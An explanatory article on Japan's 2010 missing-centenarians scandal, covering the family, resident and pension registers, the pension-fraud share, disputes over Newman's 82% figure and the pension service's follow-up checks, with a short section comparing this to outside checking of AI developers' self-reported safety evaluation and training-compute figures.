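# Japan's missing centenarians and the checking of AI developers' self-reported safety figures

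## What happened in Japan in 2010, and why compare it with AI developers' reports?

In the summer of 2010, Japanese officials tried to find the country's oldest citizens and could not locate several hundred of them. Local governments had listed these people as alive and, in most cases, aged 100 or more. Some had died decades earlier, others had left home and never come back, and often nobody could tell the officials which. A search of an older set of records then found the names of 234,354 people who would have been at least 100 and for whom the state had no address. The press called them Japan's missing centenarians.

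People now cite the episode as a warning about self-reported figures, meaning numbers or statuses supplied by the party they describe or by someone with an interest in them. A death in Japan normally entered the official records when the family reported it, and the family could lose a pension by doing so. Companies that build AI systems are in a similar position when they publish the results of their own safety tests. The Japanese case has some bearing on whether an outside check would catch a false figure from one of these companies, but how much depends on details that the headlines of 2010 tended to leave unclear.

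### The man in Adachi Ward

Local governments in Japan update their lists of centenarians before Respect for the Aged Day, a public holiday each September. Early in 2010, welfare officials in Adachi, a ward in northern Tokyo, began trying to meet Sogen Kato, whom they had listed as the oldest man in the city. According to the Associated Press' *Man listed as Tokyo's oldest had been dead decades* (2010), the family repeatedly chased them away, saying that Kato was well but did not want to see anyone.

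The officials grew suspicious and went to the police, who forced their way into the house on 28 July, six days after what would have been Kato's 111th birthday. They found a mummified body in bed, dressed in underwear and pyjamas and covered with a blanket. Kato's granddaughter told investigators that about thirty years earlier he had said he wanted to be a living Buddha and had shut himself in the room. Old newspapers in the room suggested that he had died around November 1978, aged 79. The autopsy could not establish the cause of death.

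Kato's wife, a teacher with her own pension, died in 2004, and the teachers' mutual aid association began paying a survivor's pension to Kato, who had by then been dead for about 26 years. About 9.45 million yen went into his account between October 2004 and June 2010, and roughly 6 million of it was withdrawn before the police arrived. In August they arrested Kato's daughter, aged 81, and granddaughter, aged 53, on suspicion of illegally receiving about 9 million yen, according to BBC News' *Japan police arrest relatives of dead 'centenarian'* (2010). UPI (2010), citing a Tokyo newspaper, put the total at about 18.5 million yen, which presumably includes an old-age benefit in Kato's own name as well as the survivor's pension. In November a Tokyo court gave the granddaughter a suspended sentence for fraud.

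The survivor's pension was a new payment, not an old one that nobody had stopped. The institution began paying it when the man had been dead for a quarter of a century, because every record it could consult listed him as alive.

### The search spreads

Within a week of the discovery, officials in Suginami, another Tokyo ward, could not find the city's oldest woman, Fusa Furuya, who was born in July 1897. She did not live at her registered address. Her daughter, aged 79, told officials that she knew nothing of the registration and thought her mother was with a younger brother, with whom she had lost touch. The Associated Press (2010) reported that the brother's address, just outside Tokyo, was a vacant lot. The daughter had last seen her mother around 1986, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In graying Japan, scandal over 'missing' 100-year-olds*.

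Officials admitted that they had not personally contacted either Furuya or Kato for decades. Local governments sent centenarians a letter and a gift, but usually by mail, and someone accepting the parcel did not show that the centenarian was alive. According to the Kyodo news agency, as cited by the Associated Press, officials in fewer than half of Japan's 47 prefectures routinely kept track of their centenarians in person. Families could refuse these visits, and welfare officials told The Christian Science Monitor that they had no authority to inspect a home by force if relatives objected.

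The health minister, Akira Nagatsuma, now wanted local officials to see everyone over 110 in person. *Missing centenarians cause angst in aging Japan* (Talmadge, 2010) put that group at fewer than 100 people. Municipalities began visiting their centenarians, and the number they could not account for rose daily. On 4 August it was 33 people in 11 prefectures, according to The Japan Times.

Not all the cases were like the Kato household. In Soka, north of Tokyo, a son said that his father had walked out about 20 years before and disappeared. In Hadano, the family of the city's oldest man had reported him missing to a family court. In Iwamizawa, on the northern island of Hokkaido, the register listed a woman of 100 as living with her granddaughter, but the granddaughter had told the city the previous year that they had never lived together. In both Hadano and Iwamizawa, a relative had told a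 public body that something was wrong, yet the city still had the old person on its register. *Mystery of Japan's 230,000 missing centenarians* (McNeill, 2010) mentions a man of 64 who kept his mother's remains in a backpack because, he said, he could not afford to bury her.

Kobe, a large port city in western Japan, announced on 10 August that it could not account for 105 centenarians, more than the 88 the rest of the country had reported missing by then. One was a woman of 125, on paper the oldest person in Japan, whose registered address had been a park since 1981. Another 22 people listed as 100 or over had not used nursing care insurance or the medical insurance for people aged 75 and over, so the city added them to its list of people to visit.

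Kobe already knew about the 105 missing centenarians. Officials told Kyodo News that city staff had made home visits, failed to find these people, and left them out of the city's annual reports on centenarians to the health ministry. Kobe's self-reported figure was therefore right in this respect, but the city had not corrected the underlying register. Nobody outside the city offices had reason to suspect a problem until journalists and ministers started asking.

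Five years earlier another Tokyo ward, Arakawa, had put a 110-year-old woman on its centenarian list without ever establishing where she was. The health ministry's yearly centenarian figures, published in September 2005, ranked her 19th among the oldest people in the country. Nobody had seen her for 40 years. Her relatives had kept saying that she was staying with one family member or another, and a daughter-in-law had been accepting her health insurance benefits. Two weeks after the figures were published, the family asked the ward to erase her entry and not to look for her, and gave no reason. *Ward delists missing woman, 110* (The Japan Times, 2005) describes the case.

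That same month the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare asked municipalities to recheck their figures and published the results in *国内百歳以上高齢者数等訂正関係資料について* (2005), a notice of corrections. The national total fell from 25,606 to 25,554. Most of the difference came from Kitakyushu, which had miscounted by 36, and much of the rest from people who had died over the summer but whom local offices had not yet removed. The ministry also announced that municipalities had confirmed the whereabouts of all 87 elders it had publicly named. It is not clear whether the Arakawa woman was among them. Confirmation meant a visit, a telephone call or something similar, to the old person or the family. The Arakawa relatives had been giving satisfactory answers for years, so a call to them would not have revealed a problem.

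Arakawa and Kobe both sent in a count of centenarians. Kobe had looked for the people it was counting and removed those it could not find, while Arakawa had not looked. The ministry could not have told from the totals alone which place had checked.

### Three records

Much of the confusion in 2010, and in retellings since, comes from running together three separate sets of records.

The family register, or *koseki*, is the oldest. Saito, a demographer, traces it to an 1871 law that took effect in February 1872 and gave each family one sheet, to which clerks added every newborn. It also records marriages, adoptions, divorces and deaths. Municipalities keep it under Justice Ministry rules. It shows who belongs to which family and does not track where people live now, although an attached supplement has room for their addresses.

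To remove a dead person from the family register, a relative from the same household, or someone else with a legal duty to do so, has to file a death notice at the town hall. Nakano Ward's *戸籍上生存している高齢者への対応について* (2010), a briefing by ward officials for their local assembly, sets out this rule and its one long-standing exception. If a person would be 100 or more, and an inquiry has found no information about whether or where they are living, the municipality may remove the entry itself, with permission from the head of the regional legal affairs bureau. Nakano had done this in bulk in the mid-1990s, when it computerised its registers, and afterwards only in a few cases where the family asked. There was little reason to hurry, because a name left on a family register does not by itself bring anyone a pension or a birthday letter.

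The resident register, which also belongs to the municipality, records who lives at which address. It matters far more from day to day than the family register, because local services, the census and the yearly count of centenarians all draw on it. Residents report their own moves, and the town hall records deaths from the same notice that updates the family register. Ryuichi Kaneko, of Japan's national population research institute, told The Christian Science Monitor that the system "depends on reports by third parties". Unlike with the family register, the law requires a municipality to delete a resident whose whereabouts it cannot confirm, as The Japan Times noted in the Arakawa case. But this duty has no effect until somebody tries to confirm where the resident is, and Kobe shows that a municipality could fail to carry it out even then.

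The pension roll is the list of people whom the Japan Pension Service pays, about 36 million of them in 2010. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare's leaflet *高齢者の所在不明問題について* explains how the service learns of deaths. When a pensioner dies, the relatives must send a death notice to the pension office, separately from the one they file at the town hall. In case they forget, the service also checks its roll against a national network of resident records, which includes the town hall's information, before each of the six payments it makes in a year. If the check finds a death, the service suspends the payment and asks the family for the missing notice.

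About 230,000 pensioners had no resident code on file, so the service could not match them this way. Instead, it asked them to return a form each year in their birthday month, called a status declaration, stating that they were alive. The service stopped the pension if no form arrived, but otherwise kept paying, no matter who had filled in the form. The Japan Times reported that in Hashima, in central Japan, the family of a man missing since 1994 asked the police to search for him while also sending in annual reports on his living conditions. They collected about 7 million yen over 14 years.

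In the leaflet it is the father who spots the hole in the safety net: people who hide a death in order to keep the pension will not tell the town hall either. Comparing one record with another kept for a different purpose, a cross-check, is a sensible way to catch forgetfulness. But a death at home normally entered all three Japanese records by way of a relative filling in a form. When the relative kept quiet, the resident register and the pension roll agreed with each other perfectly, and both were wrong. (The pension service did have better comparisons to make, and began making them after the scandal.)

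### Two counts

Two official numbers came out of the search, from two ministries working on two different registers. They differ by a factor of about 400.

The smaller figure came from the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, which asked municipalities to tell the pension service about old people they had looked for and not found. By late August 2010, 1,482 of 1,750 municipalities had replied. Of these, 1,360 had nobody to name, 81 named 271 people in total, and 41 were still preparing an answer, some because they first had to consult a review board on personal data. The ministry's *市区町村が確認している主として100歳以上の行方不明高齢者への対応について* (2010) gives these figures. In October the municipalities reported another 313 people, bringing the total to 584. The ministry's *昨年夏に把握した所在不明高齢者事案に関するその後の状況* (2011), published early that year, gives an account of these cases.

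The 584 were people whom local officials listed as residents but could not locate. Osaka prefecture had 129 and Hyogo, which includes Kobe, had 124, while seven prefectures had none. The pension service later confirmed that two of the 584 were alive and received replies saying the same of 29 more, whom it had not yet visited. Some may have been under 100, since the ministry described the first 271 as "mainly" aged 100 or over. Only 77 were drawing a pension when the municipalities reported them, which limits how many of the cases could have been pension fraud.

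The best-known figure comes from the Justice Ministry, which had local offices check the family registers from late August. By early September they had covered about 47 million of the country's 52.6 million registers. They counted people who were listed as living, would be at least 100, and had no address in the supplement. On Friday 10 September the ministry announced that it had found 234,354. *234000 centenarians listed in registries missing* (The Japan Times, 2010) reported that 77,118 of them would have been 120 or older and 884 at least 150. About a tenth of the registers had not been checked, so the full number was probably somewhat higher.

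The ages alone showed that a good part of this list was wrong. The oldest person known to be alive in the world that August was a woman of 114, according to the Gerontology Research Group, an organisation cited by Talmadge that tracks extreme ages. A third of the Justice Ministry's names belonged to people who would have been at least 120. Most of the entries had been correct when clerks made them, but nobody had updated them. A ministry official quoted anonymously in CBS News' *More Than 230,000 Centenarians Missing in Japan* thought that many of the people had died, lost touch with relatives or moved overseas.

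According to Nakano's briefing, the ward had 614 people aged 100 or more on its family registers and addresses for 158 of them. Of the 456 without an address, 98 would have been between 120 and 141 years old. The Justice Ministry had just told municipalities, on 6 September, that they could strike out the entries for people in that oldest group because they were very likely to be dead. The slower procedure still applied to anyone between 100 and 119.

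The two counts should hardly overlap, because people on the resident register have an address and the Justice Ministry was counting people who had none. This was easy to miss in English-language reports that summer, which used the terms "residence registries", "family registries" and "government records" without always making clear which records they meant. The Japan Times, for instance, reported that Higashi Osaka had kept "residence registries" for 228 people who would be at least 120, one of them 149, and it is hard to tell from the wording which register listed them.

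A few days after the Justice Ministry's announcement, the health ministry released its yearly count of living centenarians, 44,449, which the Associated Press' *Number of Japanese at least 100 years old rises* said was considered more reliable than the family registers. The 234,354 names from the family registers, more than five times as many, were not included in that count. They were not used to calculate life expectancy either, a health ministry official told CBS News. The larger number came from the register on which the least depended. The smaller number, which came from officials looking for particular people at particular addresses, is a more useful guide to what happens when a record relies on an interested party's word.

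### The comparison with AI developers

Before releasing a large AI model, a company usually runs safety evaluations to test whether the model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous, such as giving real help to a person who wants to make a biological weapon. It publishes the results in a system card, along with a description of its safeguards. The company also knows the model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, and some laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer for both kinds of figure, but the developer has a product to sell and may prefer a low danger score or a compute figure just under the legal threshold. Kato's relatives likewise knew the truth and stood to lose by telling it. Readers of a system card are also somewhat like the health ministry with the totals from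 Kobe and Arakawa, because they get a number without seeing what checking, if any, was behind it.

The remedy most often proposed is a third-party audit, in which an outside body checks the developer's claims using information that is not public, such as the model itself or its training records. The closest equivalent in Japan was the home visit, in which an official tried to see the old person face to face. Adachi's officials did not get past the front door until the police came with them, and an auditor who needs the developer's permission may also be kept out. The comparison is weaker once the checker has access. Anyone who saw the bed could tell whether Kato was alive, but the result of a safety evaluation depends partly on how hard the testers worked to draw the dangerous ability out of the model, so two honest teams can get different answers from the same system. Training compute is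 closer to the Japanese case because it has a correct value, but most of the evidence for that value is in the developer's own logs.

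## Why did the dead stay on the registers, and how much of it was pension fraud?

Most of the missing people stayed on Japan's registers because nobody had reported their deaths to a town hall, and the town halls had little way of finding out. In some households, relatives hid a death to keep receiving a pension. The government never published a count of those households, but its follow-up of the 584 people municipalities could not find suggests such households were a small minority.

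### How a death reaches the register

By law, relatives who lived with the dead person must report the death. If there are none, the duty passes to anyone else in the household, and then to the owner or manager of the house or land where the person died. The Justice Ministry's *戸籍事務へのマイナンバー制度導入のため更に検討を要する事項*, a paper for an advisory panel on the family register law, explains how these rules developed. Until 1976 nobody outside that list could file a death notice, so a son living in another town could not report his mother's death, even if he dealt with her body. An amendment that year allowed but did not require relatives who lived elsewhere to file, and another in 2007 did the same for legal guardians, because more old people were dying without any contact with their families.

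Whoever files a death notice has to attach a doctor's death certificate or a post-mortem certificate. The clerk checks the notice against the certificate and should normally refuse a notice without one. The town hall that accepts the notice also issues the permit for burial or cremation, so a family that wants a lawful funeral has to register the death first.

These rules protect well against registering a living person as dead, which the ministry wants to avoid because a death ends a person's legal rights, dissolves a marriage and opens an inheritance. They do much less to prevent a dead person from staying registered as alive, because they take effect only when someone files a form. The burial permit puts some pressure on families to report deaths, since anyone who hides a death usually has to hide the body too. Few households could keep a body in bed for three decades, as Kato's relatives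 did.

Town halls can legally question whether a notice is true, but in practice they compare papers and ask a few questions at the counter. The Justice Ministry's paper describes visits to the scene as unrealistic for an office that handles so many notices. Clerks refer doubtful cases to the regional legal affairs bureau, a branch of the ministry, which can interview people and collect documents. The bureau also had trouble investigating, because the law did not spell out its power to do so and some public bodies declined to help, citing privacy.

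Officials sometimes learn of an unreported death, for instance when a tenant dies alone and the landlord does not file a report. The municipality can then demand a report by a deadline and, if none arrives, enter the death itself with the bureau's permission. But it can do this only if it knows the person is dead, so the procedure did not help with someone who had left home in 1970 and never written to their family.

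A death notice may also have to pass from one town hall to another, because the municipality that keeps a person's family register is often not the one where the person lived. Saito, Yong and Robine (2012), in *The mystery of Japan's missing centenarians explained*, suspected that many notices got lost on the way, since some offices had not yet computerised and were still updating the second register by hand. A dead person could therefore stay on one of the registers even if the family had reported the death as the law required. Saito, Ishii and Robine (2021), in *Centenarians and Supercentenarians in Japan*, report that these errors have since become less common as computers have linked the two systems.

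### Striking out the very old

A 1957 exception let municipalities remove a person over 100 from the register without a death notice if an inquiry turned up nothing. In September 2010, the Justice Ministry relaxed the rule for people who would be at least 120 if they were alive. Municipalities could then apply to remove them based on age and a missing address alone, though the legal affairs bureau still had to approve the application.

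Nakano, a Tokyo ward with 614 people over 100 on its family registers and no address for 456 of them, shows how little the older procedure achieved. When the ward computerised its registers in fiscal 1995, staff questioned relatives as distant as uncles, aunts, nephews and nieces, then struck out the entries that qualified. Yet in 2010 the registers still listed 98 people who would have been 120 or older, and so at least 104 when the clear-out began. A few may have been added later, when their families moved their registers to Nakano, but staff had presumably missed the rest or could not meet the conditions for removing them.

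Nakano ward had about 3.2 untraceable centenarians for every thousand of its 142,618 family registers, compared with about 4.9 per thousand in the national search. So although the ward had made a real effort fifteen years earlier, its rate was still roughly two-thirds of the national rate. Nakano told the local assembly that it would apply to remove the 98 oldest, investigate the other 358, and repeat the exercise every year from 2011.

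### Where the missing people went

Nobody seems to have broken down the 234,354 names by cause. Saito and colleagues could only list possible explanations. One was the poor links between the two registers. Another was natural disasters such as the Isewan typhoon of 1959 and the Kobe earthquake of 1995, after which many records were lost or not properly filed. Everyone on the Justice Ministry's list was born by 1910, so those still alive in 1995 would have been at least 84. Deaths in the Second World War may also have gone unreported, because an air raid could kill both a man and the relatives who would have filed the notice, and destroy the town hall.

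Other people moved away. Some emigrated and died abroad, and some farm workers who went to the cities for the winter stayed there without telling their families. Suicide, accidents and homelessness probably account for other cases. Japan has had penalties for failing to report a death since 1886, but these have no effect when the people who could report it do not know about it.

In some cases the municipality had the information and did not use it. After the scandal the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which oversees the resident register, wrote to the prefectures about old people who had died or moved but were still registered. It blamed some of these cases on poor coordination between the register staff and other departments. Kobe's 105 missing centenarians fit that description well. The ministry told welfare departments to notify the register office promptly of anything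 that contradicted the register, and told the register office to check the report and correct the entry. It also suggested using mail that is delivered only to the person named on it.

A register doesn't show whether a relative failed to report a death because they were lying, had lost touch, or had died too. Only the first is fraud, so the number of wrong entries is a poor guide to how much fraud there was.

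### How many were drawing a pension

The question of pension fraud can be answered for the smaller count, the 584 people whom municipalities had looked for and not found. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare checked them against the pension roll in two batches and followed up on everyone still receiving payments.

| | August 2010 list | October 2010 list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not pensioners | 225 | 204 | 429 |
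| Payments already stopped | 21 | 57 | 78 |
| Payments continuing | 25 | 52 | 77 |
| *of whom: found or declared alive* | 2 | 29 | 31 |
| *of whom: payments then stopped* | 23 | 23 | 46 |
| All missing people | 271 | 313 | 584 |

After the follow-up, the service stopped payments to 46 people, about 8% of the 584 missing. Nearly three-quarters of the missing were not pensioners. Of the 155 who were, the service had stopped paying slightly more than half before the municipalities sent in their names.

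The 8% is not a fraud rate, because the service stopped a pension when it could not confirm that the pensioner was alive, either because nobody answered its inquiry or because a relative replied that the person was missing. A son who truthfully says that his father left twenty years ago is not committing fraud, and the pension may have been accumulating untouched in the father's account. In one of the 46 cases, the family reported a death and filed the notice, and the ministry found no overpayment.

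The true figure could also be higher than 8%. For 29 of the 31 people counted as alive, the only evidence was a form that somebody had sent back. If all those forms were false, and every suspended payment except the one just mentioned was fraudulent, the total would be 74 people, or about 13%. Some of the 78 earlier suspensions may also have followed years of improper payments. The ministry appears to have checked only the Japan Pension Service's roll, so the table may leave out payments like the survivor's pension in the Kato case, which came from a teachers' mutual aid association.

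A larger gap is that the 584 were people officials already knew were missing. If a family kept giving the town hall a convincing story, their dead relative would not have been on the list. It is reasonable to say that pension fraud explains a small share of the known missing, but nobody can work out from these figures how many Japanese families were concealing a death.

### Why life expectancy hardly changed

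Japan had reported the world's highest life expectancy for women for 25 years, and the news in 2010 made many people wonder whether dead centenarians had inflated it. Saito and colleagues concluded that the 234,354 names on the family register had effectively no influence on the figure, because the health ministry calculates it from the census, the resident register and vital statistics. The names also amount to only about 0.5% of all births recorded between 1872 and 1910, so the family register was more accurate than the raw count suggests.

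The 584 people on the resident register could in principle have affected life expectancy figures, but they were few, and the ministry's annual life tables for 2010 used data only up to age 97 for men and 102 for women. Saito and colleagues could not tell how many of the 584 were women young enough to be included, but reasoned that the effect must be smaller than the full number would suggest. As a rough test, they supposed that the true death rate among women over 90 was 5% higher than the official one. That would have lowered women's life expectancy at birth by about five weeks, from 86.39 years to 86.29.

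The article's weakest argument is that the full life tables, which come out every five years, are safe because the ministry bases them on the census. But the census draws on the resident register, as the article says elsewhere, so it is not a fully independent check. The conclusion depends more on the small number of people involved.

### The claim that 82% were dead

Saul Newman, a researcher at Oxford and University College London, argues that error and pension fraud account for most of what scientists think they know about extreme old age. The work won a 2024 Ig Nobel prize, a humorous version of the Nobel. Japan is one of Newman's best-known examples. In a preprint, *The global pattern of centenarians highlights deep problems in demography* (Newman, 2024), he writes that 82% of the country's people aged 100 or more "were discovered to be dead" in 2010. The news agency AFP repeated the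 figure in *Are 'blue zones' a myth?* (Lawler, 2024) and said it represented 230,000 people.

The percentage comes from the family register search, the only one that produced a number of that size. If the 234,354 names are added to the 44,449 living centenarians in the official count for 2010, the missing make up 84% of the total. Using a count from a year or two later, when more centenarians were living, lowers the share to about 82%. Similarly, Nakano's family registers had no address for 74% of the centenarians listed. On the resident register, which the government uses to count centenarians, the 584 missing people make up about 1.3% of the combined total.

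So the 82% describes the names of very old people on Japan's family registers, not the people Japan was counting as centenarians. The Justice Ministry had found that the people in that 82% had no address. It had not discovered that they were dead, although most of them surely were.

Death records also suggest that most of the centenarians in the 2010 census were alive. Japan recorded 179,086 deaths at age 100 or over between 2006 and 2015, or about 18,000 a year, according to Saito, Ishii and Robine. The census counted 43,882 centenarians, so roughly four in ten were dying each year, which is close to the death rate the same researchers give for people aged 100. If 82% of those centenarians had already been dead, only about 7,900 would have been left. More than twice that number would have had to die every year, because a death hidden decades ago does not produce a new death certificate.

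Newman told AFP that the paperwork of the Japanese centenarians was "in order, they're just dead". This fits Kato, whom officials discovered only by going to the house. It does not fit the 234,354, whom the Justice Ministry found by looking for names with no matching address. *The validity of Blue Zones demography* (Austad and Pes, 2025) makes this point in reply to Newman, attributing the number to inconsistencies between two national registries. Comparing records worked quite well for finding stale entries that nobody was trying to protect, but it did not reveal Kato's death.

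### Wrong ages

The rest of Newman's case is mostly about a different error, in which a living person's documents give the wrong age. A home visit would not reveal this. The age on most documents comes from an earlier one, so a mistake on the first spreads to the others, and a researcher who compares them will find that they agree perfectly. An auditor who checked an AI developer's compute figure against a summary of the logs it came from would likewise miss an error in the logs.

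Newman also argues that a small share of wrong ages grows as a group gets older. Suppose a group of a million 50-year-olds includes 100 people who are really 40. The younger people are less likely to die in any given year, so their share of the survivors rises. Newman writes that they make up more than half of the group by a recorded age of 85, and all of it by 100. This cannot be right for any normal population. The 100 could be a majority at 85 only if fewer than 100 of the real 50-year-olds had lived that long, and in Japan today more than half do. Their share does rise, though, and the effect could matter a good deal at ages that hardly anyone reaches. The 2010 census found 78 people aged 110 or over in Japan. Ten false entries would badly distort that number but make no visible difference to the count of people over 100.

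Newman's international evidence is stronger. Using United Nations data for 236 countries and territories, he calculated the proportion of people in their early eighties who reached 100. Malawi ranked in the top three every year from 1983 to 2011, despite having one of the lowest life expectancies in the world, which is hard to explain without bad data. Iceland, which has excellent records, ranked 79th in 2021. Life expectancy at birth explained 93% of the variation in countries' death rates at ages 70 to 74, but only 33% of the variation in survival from 80 to 100. *Red zones: the true color behind the myth of blue zones geographic longevity*, an article sympathetic to Newman, also cites his finding that the introduction of birth certificates in the United States was associated with an 80% fall in the number of people recorded as reaching 110.

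Japan's age records are harder to challenge, because clerks have been adding newborns to the family register since 1872 and recording their exact dates of birth since 1881. Mistakes still happen, and Saito, Ishii and Robine think the age of Shigechiyo Izumi, who supposedly died at 120 in 1986, was wrong. Clerks have also copied the older entries onto new forms several times, and nobody can now detect any copying errors. Outside researchers can do little to check the registers, because since 1976 only family members have been able to request a person's family register.

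The sharpest disagreement is about Okinawa, the southern island prefecture famous as a "blue zone", a place with unusually many very old people. Fighting in 1945 destroyed most of its family registers. Newman told Michigan Public (2024) that the best predictor of where Okinawa's centenarians live is where American bombing burned the birth records. Austad and Pes reply that copies of some records survived and that officials used them to rebuild the rest. They cite a check of 52 Okinawan centenarians in which the stated age matched the documents in 49 cases, and point out that the 2010 search found no missing centenarians in Okinawa. The search result shows that Okinawa's centenarians were alive, but not that they were 100. The check of the 52 is weaker evidence if the documents were rebuilt from what people said after the war.

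Both sides have something at stake. Pes helped to identify the first blue zone, in Sardinia, and researchers who study these places published their joint rebuttal of Newman, *The Science Behind Blue Zones*, on the website of Dan Buettner, the journalist who built a lifestyle brand around the idea. *Exceptional longevity in Okinawa* (Poulain and Herm, 2024) is more persuasive than either side, because Poulain worked with Pes on the Sardinian research and might have been expected to defend Okinawa too. Poulain and Herm consider Japan's family registers highly reliable in general but see a fairly high risk of wrong ages in the rebuilt Okinawan ones. Families needed the temporary registers to get food rations, and a later study found that some people had given false ages. Poulain and Herm want researchers to check individual Okinawans' ages against independent records before relying on the island's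 figures.

A biological test might eventually settle some of these cases. Steve Horvath, an ageing researcher, developed a way to estimate age from chemical marks on DNA. He told AFP that this method can detect a child who has taken over a parent's identity but cannot yet tell a person of 115 from one of 120. Horvath found Newman's analysis convincing and also thought rigorous scientists were studying several of the blue zones.

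Newman has since expanded the argument into a book, *Morbid* (2026), which Science News' *Morbid doesn't want you to fall for antiaging hype* called a "salient takedown of longevity science". One version of the publisher's description includes the line "hundreds of thousands of the world's oldest people are actually dead", which presumably refers to the Japanese family registers again. Another version has "Blue Zones are debunked" in its place. The Blue Zones claim is still in dispute, but it concerns people who were being counted as alive, which the dead on the family registers were not.

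## Which checks found the deaths that families had not reported?

Home visits found most of them, though officials first had to work out which homes to visit. Between 2010 and 2014 the Japan Pension Service ran three large checks on whether the people it was paying were alive, using written declarations, other public records and visits. In the third, officials found 4 deaths from the declarations, 26 from resident records and another 207 from visits. These counts make the declarations look worse than they were, because they leave out several hundred deaths that families did report.

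### The status declaration

Every pensioner once had to send in a status declaration each year, and until the end of 1997 it needed either the mayor's certification or an extract from the family register. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, a signature was enough from January 1998, when the government dropped this requirement on the advice of a committee on decentralisation to spare elderly pensioners the trouble and town halls the work.

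The old certificate made it hard for a family to report a death at the town hall while telling the pension office that the person was well. After January 1998 a family could do this, and for almost nine years the pension authorities had no routine comparison that would have caught it. The certificate would not have revealed Sogen Kato's death, however, because the town hall's registers listed him as alive.

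In 2004 the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications urged the health ministry to abolish the declaration and use the new national network of resident records instead. Automatic matching began in December 2006. Pensioners whose name, date of birth, sex and address matched in both sets of records no longer had to submit a declaration. Everyone else kept receiving the form until they wrote their resident code on it. The number of people on paper declarations fell from about 6 million in fiscal 2006 to about 170,000 in fiscal 2013.

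Many of the people still handled on paper had probably moved house or ignored the box for the code. But a family that had reported a death at the town hall and wanted to keep the pension had a good reason to leave the box empty, because the code would have linked the pension to a record of the death. False declarations were therefore most likely to be found in this group. The first and third checks covered only this group, while the second also covered the rest of the pension roll.

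### The random sample

The first check began in June 2010, about a month before the police went into Kato's house. The pension service wanted to know whether people aged 85 or over who were on paper declarations were alive. According to the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare, the service drew 840 of them at random, then dropped 65 who did not belong in the survey and 5 who had moved abroad. Staff from local pension offices went to the homes of the other 770 and asked to meet them.

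They confirmed that 695 were alive and learned that 48 had died. The service had already stopped paying 47 of the 48. Another 27 people were possibly missing, and it had stopped paying 5 of those. It was still paying pensions for 23 people, one dead and 22 possibly missing, or 3.0% of the sample.

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare then estimated the number of such people nationwide. It sent out declaration forms by month of birth, and 11.6% of the April forms went to people aged 85 or over. Applying that share to the year's 232,695 forms gave about 27,000 people, and 3.0% of 27,000 is about 800. The ministry warned against applying the result to other pensioners, most of whom were younger or had their records matched automatically.

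The figure of 800 was far too high. Staff went back to the 22 unconfirmed pensioners, this time on visits that the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare described as having legal force, and found 21 of them alive. The service suspended the other one's pension. That left two doubtful cases in the sample instead of 23, and the same multiplication gives about 70 people nationwide. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 people to about 250.

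The one confirmed death occurred in 1999, the year after the town halls stopped certifying declarations. Someone had presumably been returning the form for about a decade.

It isn't clear why the 21 living pensioners were so hard to find, but many were probably in hospitals or nursing homes, or staying with a relative. In the second check, more than 25,000 people who answered for a pensioner wrote that the pensioner didn't live at the address on file. Very old people are often away from home, so a visitor who fails to meet one learns little about whether that person is alive.

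The pension service had some leverage that Adachi's welfare officials lacked. It could suspend payments to anyone who failed without good reason to prove they were alive, and it would pay the arrears if the person turned up. A family could still refuse to open the door, but it risked losing the payments. But a living 90-year-old whose relatives ignored the letters could also lose their income for some months.

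In August 2010 the service also checked all 59 of its pensioners aged 110 or over, the age group that had most worried the health minister. It used information from municipalities, or visits where the municipalities had none. It found 53 alive. Five had died, all since the start of July, and the service had not overpaid any of them. The last, in Nagano prefecture, was missing. The check led to one suspended pension.

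### Pensioners who had not seen a doctor

The second check started with medical insurance records. People in their eighties rarely go a year without treatment, and the evidence of treatment comes mainly from clinics and hospitals. A relative can keep a death off the resident register by not reporting it, but to maintain a plausible medical record they would need someone to see a doctor in the dead person's name.

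The service obtained the names of people aged 76 or over who had not used their medical insurance between July 2009 and June 2010, and found 341,312 of them on the pension roll, slightly under 1% of all pensioners. In November 2010 it sent each of them a declaration to fill in, and in December it wrote again to those who had not answered. The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare published interim results the following February.

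By mid-January, 320,741 forms had come back. Relatives or other representatives had filled in at least 70,703 of them. In 2,117 cases they wrote that the pensioner was dead, and in 535 cases they wrote that they did not know where the pensioner was or could not contact the pensioner.

The service had already processed 2,058 of the 2,117 deaths through ordinary death notices, which left 59. Of the 535 missing people, it suspended payments to 506, had already dealt with 18 in the normal way, and kept paying 11 because a family court had appointed someone to look after their property.

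Staff also visited 62 people aged 100 or over who had not replied or whose letters had come back undelivered. They found 55 alive and 6 dead, and could not confirm the last one. All six deaths had happened since the start of December, after the first letters went out, so nobody had hidden them for long.

The service suspended 572 pensions that February, 565 of them because of what a relative or other representative had written on the form. Several hundred families had not volunteered that a pensioner was dead or missing, but said so when asked. Many had perhaps not heard from the pension authorities about this for years, because automatic matching meant they did not have to fill in the yearly form.

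The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which audited the pension service in 2018, put the final count at 270 dead and 1,414 missing. Roughly two-thirds of these cases were identified after the interim results. The service had planned to send certified letters to the people under 100 who had not replied, ask town halls for help, and visit where necessary, but the final figures are not broken down by method.

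About one in 200 of the people on the list turned out to be dead or missing, so going a year without medical care was weak evidence of death. The check was useful because it cut the whole pension roll down to a number of people the service could write to. Following up was still expensive, and the health ministry asked for 2.6 billion yen in its 2011 budget to pay for visits and for correcting pension records.

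The check was weakest where a representative replied that the pensioner was living at the address on the letter, which happened in 42,742 cases. The service intended to confirm these replies with town halls and to visit some of the homes. A household like Kato's would presumably have been on the list, but if the family had returned the form, the town hall would have confirmed what they wrote.

### The 7,207 declarations

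In August 2013 officials learned of another family who had been collecting a dead relative's pension. The town hall knew of the death and had deleted the resident record, but the pension service had not linked its own record to that one, and someone posing as the pensioner kept sending it declarations. The fraud relied on the gap that had opened in 1998.

The Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare responded by checking everyone aged 75 or over who was on paper declarations, except people whose nursing care insurance premiums were deducted from their pensions. Municipalities confirm that a person is still insured before they collect a premium this way, so the deduction meant that another public body believed the pensioner was alive. The age limit and this exception left about 8,000 of the 170,000 people on declarations to check.

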